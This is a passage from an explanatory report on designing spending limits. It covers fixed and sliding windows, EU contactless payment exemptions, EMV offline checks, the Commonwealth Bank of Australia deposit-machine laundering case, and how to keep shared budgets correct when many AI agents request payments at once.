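2. If the result is within the limit, approve the request and keep the new total. Otherwise refuse it.

With a lifetime limit of $1,000, the account can spend $1,000 in total, and the count never resets. Stripe offers this as an "all time" interval. A replacement card also inherits the spending limits of the card it replaces, because otherwise a cardholder could start again from zero by reporting a card lost. If a manager adds another $1,000 every morning without looking at the payments, the lifetime limit becomes a fixed daily window.

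| Counting rule | Most in a few minutes | Most in any 24 hours | Most in any 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | $2,000 | $2,000 | $366,000 |
| Sliding window | $1,000 | $1,000 | $365,000 |
| Token bucket | About $1,000 | $2,000 | $366,000 |
| Running total, no reset | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

### The slow drain and a second window

The choice among the first three rules barely matters over a year. Someone who takes $1,000 every day ends up with $365,000 without the system ever refusing a request.

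A second limit over a longer window greatly reduces this. Suppose the company keeps the daily limit and adds one of $5,000 in any 30 days, using sliding windows for both. A span of 365 days consists of twelve 30-day periods and five extra days, so thirteen windows cover it and no one can spend more than 13 × $5,000 = $65,000. A person can reach that maximum by spending $1,000 on each of the first five days of every period and on each of the five extra days.

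A limit of *C* in any *W* days allows at most *C* × (*D*/*W*, rounded up) over *D* days. If several limits apply, use the smallest result.

A limit that resets each calendar month would allow the same $65,000, since a 365-day span can touch 13 months, but it is weaker over short periods. A thief could take $10,000 in ten days, with $5,000 in the last five days of January and $5,000 in the first five days of February. With the sliding window this would take 35 days.

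The daily limit is also needed because, with only the 30-day limit, the whole $5,000 could go in a minute. The daily limit spreads it over at least four days, which gives someone a chance to notice. Web services have the same problem with request quotas. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026) warn in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, a draft internet standard, that a client may use most of a long window's quota in a much shorter time, and suggest adding a short window.

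Open Banking's *VRP Payments under Sweeping Access* (2026) covers long-lasting permissions that let a payment firm take varying amounts from a customer's account at a British bank. Each permission must state a maximum per payment and a maximum per period. Periods range from a day to a year, and banks must be able to apply limits for several periods at once.

A period can start on the date of the customer's consent or follow the calendar. If it follows the calendar, the first period gets a reduced limit. For example, a customer who agrees to £3,000 a month on June 21 has ten days of June left, so the firm can take £1,000 before July 1. This prevents the firm from taking two full limits around the first reset, but it can still take £6,000 around the end of July, with £3,000 on each side of the August 1 reset.

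### Number and value

Nebras's standard for payments through third-party apps allows caps on the number and total value of payments over the whole life of a customer's permission.

A cap on the number of payments needs a per-transaction limit as well, because a customer allowed five payments a day could otherwise send $1 million in each. A cap on total value alone is weak against "salami" fraud, in which a thief takes tiny amounts from many accounts. If the receiving account had a limit of $1,000 a day, a thief could still collect one cent from each of 100,000 customers every day. A limit of 50 incoming payments a day would reduce that to 50 cents, but would be impractical for a shop.

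Suppose an account can make at most *N* payments in a window, each of at most *P*, with a total value of at most *V*. The most it can spend in that window is the smaller of *V* and *N* × *P*. If *V* is $1,000 a day and *P* is $200, a limit of four payments a day caps spending at $800. A limit of ten payments a day would allow $2,000, so the $1,000 value limit caps spending instead.

A limit on the number of payments directly counters splitting, but it also affects honest people who buy many small things. A caretaker who makes 12 trips to the hardware shop in a day for $8 parts spends less than $100 but would exceed a limit of ten payments a day. When the concern is losing money, a value limit is usually better, with a generous count limit as a backstop.

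### Choosing the amount

One way to set a daily limit is to divide the loss the company could bear by the number of days it would take to notice and stop a theft. A thief who spent up to the limit every day would then take no more than the loss the company had planned for.

Suppose a company reviews its accounts every 30 days and needs up to 15 more days to query a strange payment. Thefts that began just after a review could continue for 45 days, so a limit of $1,000 a day puts about $45,000 at risk. A fixed window or token bucket could add as much as $1,000 more. If the company can bear a loss of only $9,000, it needs a limit of $200 a day or a way to stop thefts within nine days. Combining the $1,000 daily limit with the additional limit of $5,000 in any 30 days reduces the amount at risk over 45 days to $10,000.

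The detection time should reflect a slow case, because if 45 days is only the typical time, about half of thefts will last longer. Companies also tend to take much longer than 45 days. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers. The typical case lasted 12 months before detection, and the median loss was $104,000, according to the trade magazine Professional Security.

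Longer frauds also had larger losses. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown, gives a median loss of $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. The survey it summarizes includes only discovered frauds, so it may understate how long frauds last.

A company that needs 12 months to notice a theft would have to set its daily limit at about $123 to keep the loss to $45,000, which would interfere with a lot of ordinary purchasing. It could instead keep the $1,000 daily limit and cap spending at about $3,460 in any 30 days. Faster detection is better still if the company can afford it, because halving the detection time roughly halves the possible loss without blocking any legitimate payments.

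Hyperlane presents its limit as a way to give owners time to notice an attack and pause transfers. If the owners of the $1 million bucket pause transfers within two hours, an attacker can take at most about $1.08 million, most of it in the first burst.

### Blocking honest spending

Honest spending is uneven, so a limit that is high enough for an average day can block purchases at busy times. Wormhole (2024), a service that moves assets between blockchains, reported that several blockchains were frequently at nearly 100% of their 24-hour limits, often because honest users were moving money in and out of the same blockchain.

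Wormhole chose to subtract incoming transfers from outgoing ones for certain tokens with stable prices. This leaves honest users more room under the limit, but a thief could then take the original limit plus whatever other people had brought in. Counting every movement, by contrast, can use up the limit too quickly. For example, MetaMask counts $10 that a user converts into one currency and then into another as $20 of outflow.

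A limit's effect also depends on what happens to transfers that exceed it. Wormhole queues them and says it holds none for longer than 24 hours. If so, a theft large enough to exceed the limit would still go out in full within a day unless someone intervened, so the limit delays the money more than it caps it. A delay is much easier on honest users than a refusal, and it works well if somebody is watching the queue.

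A $1 daily limit puts only $45 at risk over 45 days, but it makes the card useless. The US government imposed similar restrictions in 2025. An executive order required agencies to freeze employees' cards from February 26 to March 28, according to GSA SmartPay. Fortune (2025) reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had also reduced the limits on some purchase cards to $1. The freeze was expected to affect about 100 purchases a week by Defense Department researchers working on equipment such as helmets and body armor.

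Changing the type of limit can sometimes reduce both the legitimate spending it blocks and the amount at risk. Suppose a department spends about $300 on an ordinary day and $1,500 on ten busy days a year. A sliding limit of $1,000 a day blocks some spending on every busy day and puts $45,000 at risk over 45 days. Raising it to $1,500 stops the blocking but increases the amount at risk to $67,500. A token bucket that holds $1,500 and refills by $500 a day allows a full busy day's spending and puts only $1,500 + 45 × $500 = $24,000 at risk. However, the bucket takes about a week of ordinary spending to refill, so it would still block some spending if two busy days fell in the same week.

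### Random checks below the threshold

Random checks on small payments complement a limit because nobody can know in advance which payments will be checked. Some card terminals ask for extra checks on randomly chosen purchases (Cumulative limits on cards and deposit machines).

Splitting a payment can help a thief stay under a threshold, but it makes random checks more likely to catch the theft. Suppose a company checks 2% of small payments at random, and each check exposes any theft. A thief who takes $1,000 in one payment a day has a 40% chance (0.98^45) of avoiding every check for 45 days. If the thief splits each day's $1,000 into ten payments of $100, the chance falls to about 1 in 9,000 (0.98^450). On average, the first check comes at the 50th payment, which is day 50 with one payment a day and day 5 with ten.

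Real checks are less reliable because a single $100 payment may look ordinary. A reviewer who also looks at the account's other recent payments is more likely to see the pattern. At $70 per check, checking 2% of 10,000 small payments costs $14,000, compared with $700,000 for checking all of them.

The available evidence concerns surprise audits, which are broader than checks on single payments. The 2018 edition of the ACFE's survey, *Report to the Nations*, found that organisations with surprise audits had 51% lower losses and detected fraud 54% faster. *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights*, by the accounting firm Brady Ware, reports 50% lower median losses in the latest edition. Brady Ware writes that the audits "reduce" losses, but the ACFE claims only an association. Organisations that carry out surprise audits probably have better controls in general, so the audits may explain only part of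 the difference.

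## Cumulative limits on cards and deposit machines

A shopper can tap a contactless card for a small purchase without entering a PIN, but after several taps the terminal asks for it. A limit on each payment keeps unchecked payments small, and a counter restricts how much can go through before the next check. EU payment law and the international standard for chip cards both combine the two. Commonwealth Bank of Australia ran cash deposit machines for more than five years with a limit on each deposit but no counter, and later paid a record penalty.

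### Tapping without a PIN in the EU

EU law generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, which means the payer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a card) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment providers skip this for some small payments. Article 11 covers contactless payments in shops, and Article 16 covers remote payments such as online purchases.

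A payment must stay within the per-payment limit and within the limit on one of two counters, which restart at each authentication. The last two rows follow from the wording of the articles.

| | Contactless (Article 11) | Remote (Article 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each payment | €50 | €30 |
| Value counter | Previous payments total at most €150 | Previous payments total at most €100 |
| Number counter | At most five consecutive payments | At most five previous payments |
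| Most between authentications, value counter | €200 | €130 |
| Most between authentications, number counter | €250 | €180 |

The value counters include only "previous" payments, not the current one. A shopper who has tapped three times for €50 has reached the €150 limit but can still tap for another €50, for a total of €200. In general, a limit of *C* on previous payments and *P* on each payment allows a total of *C* + *P*. For remote payments the total is €130, for example four payments of €25 followed by one of €30.

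Article 16's limit on the number of payments also refers to previous payments, so a sixth payment of €30 can go through, for a total of €180. Article 11's limit omits the word "previous", so the current payment presumably counts, and the maximum is five contactless payments of €50, or €250. If the current payment did not count, the maximum would be €300.

The provider can choose either counter. If it allows a payment when either counter permits it, the maximums are €250 and €180. Requiring both to permit it would lower the maximums to €200 and €130. The choice also affects honest customers. Someone who buys a €3 coffee every morning must enter a PIN on the sixth day under the number counter, but can buy 51 coffees without one under the value counter. The value counter seems preferable because it is better for this customer and has the lower maximum.

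Recital 11 of the regulation, in the text published by the European Commission (2018), describes the exemption as one for low-value payments that also takes a counter into account. In practice, this rules out a very literal reading in which five contactless payments of any size are exempt. That reading is possible because the articles join their conditions with "and" and then "or".

### What restarts the counter

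Neither counter resets as time passes, so a thief who steals a card but doesn't know the PIN can take at most €200 or €250 under Article 11. A daily limit would give the thief a new allowance every midnight (How cumulative and velocity limits count).

This protection is weaker when the owner still has the card. If a thief copies the card details and makes small online purchases while the owner keeps shopping, the counter restarts each time the owner authenticates an online payment, and the thief can spend again. The thief's purchases use up the same allowance, so the owner will have to authenticate more often than usual, but few people would recognise that as a warning.

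The regulation also contains exemptions with no cumulative limit. Article 12 exempts fares and parking fees paid at unattended terminals, whatever the amount. Under Article 18, a provider with a low enough fraud rate can skip authentication for remote payments that its software rates as low-risk, up to an amount that depends on that fraud rate. The €200 and €130 maximums therefore apply only to the low-value exemptions, and someone may be able to spend more in total without authentication.

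Article 16 adds up payments "initiated by the payer", while Article 11 adds up those made with one payment instrument. The difference matters when a customer has the same card in plastic, on a phone and on a watch. One questioner asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) to confirm that the counters run separately for each device. The EBA's answer starts from the legal definition of a payment instrument, a personalised device or a set of procedures. If each device counts separately, the value counters allow 3 × €200 = €600 in total. The extra risk is probably small, because phones usually require a fingerprint, face scan or passcode for each payment.

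The UK kept the same structure with larger amounts. In 2021, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Article 11 Contactless payments at point of sale* set limits of £100 per payment and £300 for the total of previous payments. A thief could therefore take £400 under the cumulative value limit, by making a £100 payment after earlier payments had reached £300.

### Fraud on payments without authentication

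Payment fraud in the European Economic Area came to €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023, according to a joint report by the EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank (ECB). Fraud in 2024 was about 0.002% of the value of all payments, which implies total payments of roughly €210 trillion. Large transfers must make up most of this total, so the rate is almost useless for judging fraud on a €20 contactless payment.

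Card fraud rose 4% to €1.3 billion and credit transfer fraud rose 24% to €2.5 billion, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*. Fraudulent card payments were much more numerous than other kinds, which the firm says suggests that criminals may be exploiting the exemptions. However, many small frauds would also be expected if the limits were working, since they are meant to keep each theft small.

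Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that card payments with strong authentication were generally less prone to fraud than those without it. The EBA concludes that authentication remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop. The comparison supports this conclusion because providers often skip authentication for payments that are small or look safe, which should have had less fraud to begin with.

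However, the comparison does not show how much fraud the low-value exemptions allow. European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem* puts low-value contactless payments at 79% of the card transactions made without strong authentication in 2024. The other 21% presumably include online payments under other exemptions, where a thief may be able to take more at a time. These payments could account for most of the fraud, which a single rate for the whole group would hide. It would be more useful to compare the fraud rate on low-value taps with the rate on similar small payments that customers authenticated.

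Low fraud on contactless payments that were subject to limits does not show what would happen with looser ones. The questioner who wanted separate counters for each device nevertheless cited it as evidence that the payments were already secure enough. The British increase offers a better test. Researchers could compare the change in British contactless fraud per pound spent after 2021 with the trend in a country that kept the €50 limit. They would have to allow for the pandemic, which changed how people shopped around then.

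According to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*, the EBA and the ECB say newer types of fraud include targeting exempt payments and tricking customers into authenticating fraudulent payments themselves. The two bodies want new countermeasures against the second type. Cumulative counters cannot help much there, because they reset when the victim authenticates.

### Payments that the bank does not see

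Some terminals can approve a card payment offline, without contacting the bank that issued the card, so the bank cannot check its own running total first. EMVCo's *EMV 4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* (2022), part of the standard for chip cards, describes how a terminal should manage the risk:

1. Compare the payment with the floor limit, the amount at or above which the terminal flags it.
2. If the terminal keeps a log, add the payment to the most recent one from the same card, and compare the sum with the floor limit.
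3. Select some payments below the floor limit at random to send to the bank.
4. Count how many payments the card has made since it last went online, and compare the number with limits stored on the card.

The log in step 2 is meant to "prevent split sales". If the floor limit were $100, for example, a $120 sale split into two payments of $60 would trigger the flag on the second payment. But the terminal uses only the latest entry for the card, so three payments of $45 would not trigger it, though they total $135. The log also covers only that terminal, and the standard makes it optional. Even this limited form of cumulative limit is probably enough to catch a shop assistant who splits a sale in two to avoid a phone call.

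Random selection is more likely to pick payments close to the floor limit. The card network sets a basic percentage, a maximum percentage and an amount at which the percentage starts to rise. Suppose these are 10%, 50% and $40. For a payment of $85, the calculation is:

- position between $40 and the floor limit: (85 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.75
- target percentage: 10 + (50 − 10) × 0.75 = 40

The terminal then draws a whole number from 1 to 99 and selects the payment if the number is 40 or less, so the probability of selection is 40/99, or about 40%. For a $20 payment the probability is 10/99, about 10%, and for one just below $100 it is about 50%.

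This concentrates checks on the amounts where bunching would occur. Auditors looking for split purchases similarly search just below a threshold, but the terminal can act before the sale is complete. However, long runs of small payments are checked less often. Five payments of $20 have about a 59% chance of all escaping selection ((89/99)^5).

Step 4 limits runs of offline payments. The chip stores its current transaction count and the count when the card last went online, and the terminal subtracts the second from the first. If the difference exceeds a lower limit, the bank wants the next payment to go online. If the terminal cannot connect, offline payments may continue up to a second, higher limit, after which the bank may prefer to refuse them. A successful online payment in which the card verifies the bank resets the difference.

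With a floor limit of $100 and an upper limit of five payments, a stolen card could spend somewhat less than $500 offline. This bound holds only if the bank has chosen to refuse payments over the limits, because the terminal's checks only set flags and other settings determine what happens next. A card that fails to supply its counts gets both flags, but if the bank has not stored both limits on the card, the terminal skips the check.

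The count is stored on the card, so it carries over from shop to shop, while the log stays in one terminal. The standard is a technical specification and doesn't measure how much fraud either one prevents. Finding out would require comparing cards with different offline limits.

### Deposit machines with no daily limit

Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced "intelligent deposit machines" in May 2012. The machines counted cash and credited it to an account immediately, so the recipient could send it abroad at once. A machine could count 200 notes at a time, which limited each deposit to $20,000 in hundred-dollar notes (all amounts in this case are in Australian dollars). There was no daily limit, according to the *Amended Statement of Claim* (2017) from AUSTRAC, the Australian financial intelligence agency that sued the bank in August 2017.

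Monthly cash deposits rose from $868,825 through five machines in May 2012 to about $1.7 billion through 805 machines in May 2017. A depositor could remain anonymous and use a card from any bank.

Australian banks must report cash transactions of $10,000 or more, and splitting cash mainly to avoid a report is an offence, much as in the United States (Structuring: splitting cash to avoid a report). The deposit machine's limit of $20,000 per deposit was based on the number of notes it could count, and it did not stop people from making many deposits below $10,000.

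AUSTRAC alleged that between June 2014 and February 2016 about $44.8 million went through the machines into accounts that later featured in money laundering prosecutions. Of this, $26.8 million (60%) arrived in 3,351 deposits of less than $10,000, averaging about $8,000. One syndicate used 30 accounts, 29 of them in fake names, and kept 2,462 of its 2,525 deposits below $10,000. A court later sentenced two men from this syndicate to more than five and six years in prison.

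The bank admitted some of AUSTRAC's allegations and denied others, which AUSTRAC then dropped. The agreed facts include only "several million dollars" of laundering through the machines, so the larger totals remain allegations.

For almost three years, the bank also failed to report most machine deposits above the threshold. Its reporting software searched for two transaction codes. In November 2012 the bank introduced a third code to fix an error message in its online banking service, but forgot to add it to the search. The bank filed 53,506 reports late, about 95% of those due on machine deposits in the period, covering $624.7 million. AUSTRAC noticed in August 2015, when it could not find reports on two large deposits that the bank had mentioned in a separate report about suspicious activity.

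These failures were separate, because the coding error hid deposits of $10,000 or more. Correct software would still have produced no threshold reports on the 3,351 smaller deposits. A daily limit would have applied to both kinds of deposit.

The bank relied on monitoring to find the smaller deposits, but staff were sometimes slow to review the alerts. For some customers, staff did not report suspicious activity if they had reported similar activity within the previous three months. When the bank decided to close an account, it gave 30 days' notice, and in 20 cases the laundering continued during the notice period. A limit restricts deposits even while alerts are waiting for review.

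### The penalty and the remedy

On June 20, 2018, the Federal Court of Australia approved a $700 million penalty that the two sides had agreed on. AUSTRAC described it as the largest civil penalty in Australian corporate history. The judgment, *Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Commonwealth Bank of Australia Limited* (2018), divides the penalty as follows.

| Failure | Penalty |
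|---|---|
| Assessing and controlling the machines' risks | $180 million |
| Monitoring particular customers | $170 million |
| Reporting large cash deposits on time | $125 million |
| Reporting suspicious activity | $125 million |
| Running automated monitoring on 778,370 accounts | $100 million |

The late reports cost the bank about $2,300 each. The largest item, which concerns the design of the machines, covers 14 breaches. In six of them, the bank failed to introduce daily limits when it should have. The first was in early 2014, more than three years before the bank acted.

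The Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced limits in two steps, according to the statement of agreed facts with AUSTRAC attached to its *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018). In November 2017 the bank limited deposits into personal accounts with any one of its own cards to $20,000 a day. The limit did not cover business accounts or cards from other banks. The bank also did not limit how many of its cards could pay into one account, so three cards could deposit $60,000 there in a day.

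In April 2018 the bank began adding up deposits by receiving account instead of by card, and set the limit at $10,000 a day. The same limit now applies however many cards or machines the depositors use. Some businesses have higher limits because they need to deposit their takings when branches are closed. This exception is reasonable because making a shop keep its cash overnight could put staff in danger.

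### What an earlier limit would have stopped

Both sides agreed that earlier daily limits "would have disrupted money laundering activity". This seems likely, but the agreed facts contain no comparison that would show how large the effect would have been.

According to AUSTRAC, fifteen of the syndicate's accounts received about $9.24 million in cash over the 78 days from April 14 to June 30, 2015. A limit of $10,000 a day would have allowed each account $780,000 in that time, or $11.7 million for all fifteen. Five accounts exceeded $780,000, by a combined total of about $642,000. The limit would therefore have blocked at least about 7% of the money, assuming the syndicate used the accounts in the same way.

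The true share would probably have been higher, because deposits rarely arrive in equal daily amounts and the limit would have stopped the excess on busy days. But the syndicate could also have opened more accounts. Its 30 accounts could have taken in $300,000 a day under the new limit. Checking customers' identities properly would have made the limit more effective by making it harder to open many accounts. According to AUSTRAC's claim, the bank had approved most of the first 16 accounts electronically, using driver's licence details.

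To stop the syndicate entirely, the bank would have had to act on what it knew. AUSTRAC alleged that the bank had identified the pattern in 16 accounts and reported it by April 14, 2015, before any of the $9.24 million arrived.

The new limit also restarts every day, whether or not anyone has looked at the account. The bank could add a second counter, modelled on the card rules, that restarts only when the account holder proves their identity. For example, it could accept up to $50,000 through the machines before asking the account holder to visit a branch with identification. This would inconvenience some honest cash businesses a few times a year, but it would seriously hinder someone running 29 accounts in fake names.

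AUSTRAC, which receives reports from all the banks, could test whether the April 2018 limit worked by comparing suspected structuring through deposit machines at each bank before and after that date. Commonwealth Bank said it was the first in Australia to set an account-based limit of $10,000 a day, so for a time its competitors' machines could serve as a comparison group. If suspected structuring fell at Commonwealth Bank and rose by a similar amount elsewhere, the limit mostly moved the laundering to other banks.

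## Keeping the running total correct

The daily limit that Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced in April 2018 works only if each deposit machine can check what the account has already received that day. The examples so far have mostly assumed that requests arrive one at a time, but many machines, employees or AI agents may draw on one limit at the same moment. The system can then check requests against an outdated total and let through more than the limit, even if the rule itself is correct.

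### Nine credits spent and two transfers approved

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team of AI agents that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two of the agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts, at almost the same time.

| Step | Transfer A | Transfer B | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System reads a total of 9 | | 9 |
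| 2 | | System reads a total of 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 + 1 = 10, approved | | 9 |
| 4 | | 9 + 1 = 10, approved | 9 |
| 5 | Credit moves | | 10 |
| 6 | | Credit moves | 11 |

The system applied the right rule both times, but it read the total in steps 1 and 2 and did not update it until steps 5 and 6. Transfer B's authorization was stale because it relied on a total of 9, and the total was 10 by the time the credit moved.

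Databases normally stop two programs from changing the same record at once, but this does not help here because the transfers take money from two different accounts and conflict only over the team's total.

The overspending grows with the number of simultaneous requests. If *n* requests are all checked against the same total when an amount *R* remains, up to *n* × *R* can go through, which exceeds the limit by up to (*n* − 1) × *R*. Suppose the company with 20 purchasing agents has a limit of $20,000 for the team and $5,000 for each agent. If every agent requests $5,000 at the same moment, the system checks each request against a team total of zero, and $100,000 goes out. Grouping more agents under one limit catches more splitting (What counts as one transaction), but it also makes simultaneous requests more likely.

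Peng and Wu tested this with 256 transfers competing for a budget that had room for 50. Over five runs, a system that simply checked the budget before each transfer let through about 79 on average. Cedar, a policy engine (software that checks requests against written rules), let through about 81. Cedar's decisions were correct for the totals it received, but those totals were out of date.

### A human approval overtaken by other spending

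The gap between the check and the payment usually lasts a fraction of a second, but it can last hours if a person has to approve the payment. Suppose the team has spent 9 of its 10 credits and the system sends transfer A, for one credit, to a manager for approval. While she reads the request, transfer B goes through and the total reaches 10. She then approves A because the request still shows one credit left, and the team ends up spending 11. Peng and Wu call this a stale approval.

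A running total can be out of date even in an office without software. Suppose a department has $20,000 left in its budget. One director approves a $12,000 order on Monday, and another approves a $10,000 order on Tuesday using figures from before the first order. Both directors checked the budget, but the department still overspends by $2,000.

### Four remedies

The simplest fix is a global lock. The system finishes one request, from reading the total to updating it, before it starts another. This always keeps the total correct, but teams with separate budgets have to wait for each other. If a manager is reviewing a request, the system must either make everyone wait for her or release the lock and check the total again after her review.

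A database transaction groups reading the running total with updating it, so that no conflicting change can take effect in between. Teams with separate budgets can work in parallel. However, the spending rule has to be part of the trusted code that moves the money, so changing a 24-hour window to seven days means editing that code. A transaction is also a poor way to protect the total during the hours a manager might take to approve a payment.

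A fresh check at execution tests the running total against the limit again just before the payment goes out. The system must still protect the total during this check, or another payment could change it before this one is recorded, although there is less time for that to happen. Done properly, the second check prevents overspending, but it may refuse a payment that the manager has already approved.

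With a reservation, the system sets the last credit aside when it sends transfer A to the manager, so it refuses B immediately. If she rejects A, the credit becomes available again. B may have been the more useful transfer, though, so a reservation should expire if nobody decides within a reasonable time.

Reservations are the best default for money because a system can set aside part of a budget. They do not work for facts such as a supplier's risk score, which can worsen while a manager is deciding whether to approve a payment. If the payment depends on both the budget and the score, the system needs to reserve the amount and check the score again.

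### MasuGate

Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, tries to combine the safety of a transaction with rules that people can read and change separately. It handles a transfer in five steps:

1. Look up which totals the rule reads and which totals the transfer would change. The service that holds the budgets has to declare these in advance.
2. Lock those totals only, so that teams with other budgets can carry on.
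3. Check the rule against the current totals.
4. If the transfer passes, make it and update the totals before releasing the lock.
5. Record the request, the rule, the totals it used and the result.

The result must match that of processing the transfers one at a time, checking each against the total immediately before it. Peng and Wu call this policy-state serializability. With 9 credits already spent, the system would allow whichever transfer came first and refuse the other, so the total could not reach 11.

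In the test with room for 50 transfers, MasuGate, a global lock and a hand-written transaction each let through exactly 50. Peng and Wu also compared their speed by running 512 transfers across 16 budgets. When the transfers involved no extra work, the lock was slightly faster than MasuGate, at about 102 transfers a second compared with 89. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds, MasuGate was faster, at 86 a second compared with 53. Hand-written transactions were about as fast as MasuGate but harder to maintain. Five changes to the rules required editing 22 lines of trusted code, compared with four lines of trusted code and 18 lines of policy in MasuGate.

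Another test had one transfer waiting for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competitor for the same budget arrived.

| Method | Unrelated transfers finished during the wait | Competing transfer | Approved transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock held throughout | 0 of 16 | Could not overtake | Went through |
| Global lock released, then a fresh check | 16 of 16 | Went through | Refused |
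| MasuGate with a fresh check | 16 of 16 | Went through | Refused |
| MasuGate with a hold on the budget | 16 of 16 | Waited about a second, then refused | Went through |
| MasuGate with a reservation | 16 of 16 | Refused immediately | Went through |

Reservations were slower than fresh checks when many approvals were waiting. In a larger test with 64 teams, 12% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second approval period with reservations, and 18% did with fresh checks. However, fresh checks invalidated every waiting approval in that test, partly because the test always included requests competing for the same budgets. An office with few competing requests would lose far fewer approvals.

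The most informative comparison is a simulated purchasing process with shared budgets and stock. The built-in cost counter in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks and charges in one step, and it kept spending within the daily cost limit in all five runs. The toolkit checked team budgets and stock before making the database changes, and both limits failed in every run. On average, about 13 of its 72 completed purchases relied on stale authorizations, while MasuGate completed about 71 purchases, all valid. Because the same toolkit enforced the limit it checked and charged in one step but not the other two, this is good evidence that combining the check and the charge matters more than the choice of product.

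These tests used scripted requests and no live AI model, so they show how the systems handle collisions but not how often collisions occur. MasuGate's guarantee covers only changes that pass through MasuGate. It doesn't hold if an administrator edits a budget directly, or if the budget service doesn't declare a total that a rule depends on.

The most serious gap is in payments to outside systems. In the tests, the credits and budgets were in one database, so the system could update both in a single transaction. A bank or card network can't be part of that transaction. If the connection drops just after the system sends a payment, it is unclear whether the money moved. Peng and Wu suggest reserving the amount first, giving the payment a unique identifier so that a retry can't pay twice, and settling the reservation once the outcome is known. They leave designing and testing this method to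 future work, although most companies would need it.

### When a payment should count

A system could count a payment against the limit when someone requests it, when the system approves it, or when it settles, meaning the money has moved. Counting it at the request is too early, because an agent that requests ten purchases and abandons nine would use up its limit on things it never bought.

Counting a payment toward the limit only when it settles is too late unless settlement is immediate. If bank transfers take two days, the total stays at zero throughout the first day, so a daily limit of $1,000 would allow any number of $1,000 payments that day.

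*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) counts payments at settlement but keeps the delay between checking a payment and counting it short. An AI agent requests data from a website, receives a demand for payment and pays through a simulated version of UPI, India's instant payment system. An unpaid demand does not count toward the daily budget. When the agent tries to pay, the system checks a $10 limit per request and a $100 daily budget, then records the payment as settled.

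The checks reduced spending in six test scenarios from $550 to $400. All the saving came from two scenarios in which agents reached the daily budget. One of these was meant to represent normal use, and the system blocked half its requests, so the $100 budget was too low for that amount of activity.

Checking the budget before settlement does not by itself prevent overspending, although Uddin and colleagues argue that it does. In Peng and Wu's example, both checks came before either credit moved, and the team still spent 11. In APEX's listed steps, the check precedes the database transaction that records settlement. If $90 of a $100 budget is spent and two $10 payments arrive together, both could pass and take the total to $110. The system can prevent this by handling payments one at a time or by putting the check inside the transaction. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their single-machine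 setup does not reflect contention across a distributed system.

Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes a better rule for AI agents that pay in cryptocurrency. The system checks the agent's daily, weekly and monthly totals, including outstanding reservations, and reserves the new amount in one step that no other request can interrupt. The reservation becomes a permanent charge when the system returns a signed transaction to the agent. The system releases the reservation only if signing fails. If the payment has not appeared yet, the reservation stays in place, since the agent could still send the signed transaction.

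Counting a transaction toward the limit when it is signed may include payments that never happen, but it errs on the safe side. Giving each signed transaction an expiry time would reduce the overcounting, because the system could safely subtract the amount once the transaction had expired unused. The rule works only if agents have no other way to get a signature. Wang has published a test plan but no results.

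### What refunds should do

A refunded payment would apparently keep counting toward the limit in both designs, because Wang's release rule covers only failed signatures and APEX's four payment states do not include a refunded one. This is safe but inconvenient. An agent with a $1,000 daily limit that returns the wrong $900 laptop would have to wait until the next day to buy the right one.

The system should subtract each refund from the total for the day of the original charge. A same-day refund then restores today's allowance, and a refund for an earlier day does not. If the system instead subtracted every refund from the current day's total, an agent with a $1,000 daily limit could spend the full amount for five days, return everything, and then spend $6,000 on the sixth day.

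The system should also wait to subtract a refund from the running total until the money is back in the account that paid, because a store credit or a seller's promise leaves the company without the cash. Even with this rule, an agent could repeatedly buy and return goods while its net spending stayed below the limit, so a company worried about this should also cap the number of payments.

### When one matching policy is enough

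AESP lets an owner give an agent several policies and approves a payment if any one of them allows it. Wang intends each policy to grant a specific permission, such as paying up to 100 units of a digital currency to one supplier.

Suppose an owner sets a general policy of $500 a day and a second policy of $2,000 a day for a cloud computing provider. AESP keeps one running total for each agent and currency, so the agent cannot spend the combined $2,500. It could spend $500 on general purchases and then $1,500 on cloud services. If it bought $2,000 of cloud services first, the general policy would block even a $20 purchase, because the total would already be above $500.

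Under this rule, adding a policy can never reduce what the agent may do, and it widens spending when the new policy is looser than the old one in any respect. An emergency policy that allows $5,000 a day to any supplier makes the usual list of approved suppliers irrelevant for as long as it lasts. If an owner becomes worried about an agent and adds a stricter policy of $100 a day, the addition has no effect, because the $500 policy still applies until the owner withdraws it.

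Wang makes the owner responsible for avoiding overly broad policies. The owner must authorise each new policy, and the system requires a fingerprint or similar check before it raises a limit in an existing one. These safeguards help against a compromised agent, but an owner can approve five policies that each look reasonable without noticing what they allow together.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, recommend the opposite rule, in which every applicable policy must allow the payment, so the tightest limit applies. Individuals could then tighten their company's limits but not loosen them. But the $2,000 cloud policy would be useless, because the $500 policy would still apply. The sensible arrangement is to use both rules. The owner could set one ceiling for all policies combined, say $2,000 a day, and let any one matching policy permit a payment that keeps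 the total within it.

### Costs known only afterwards

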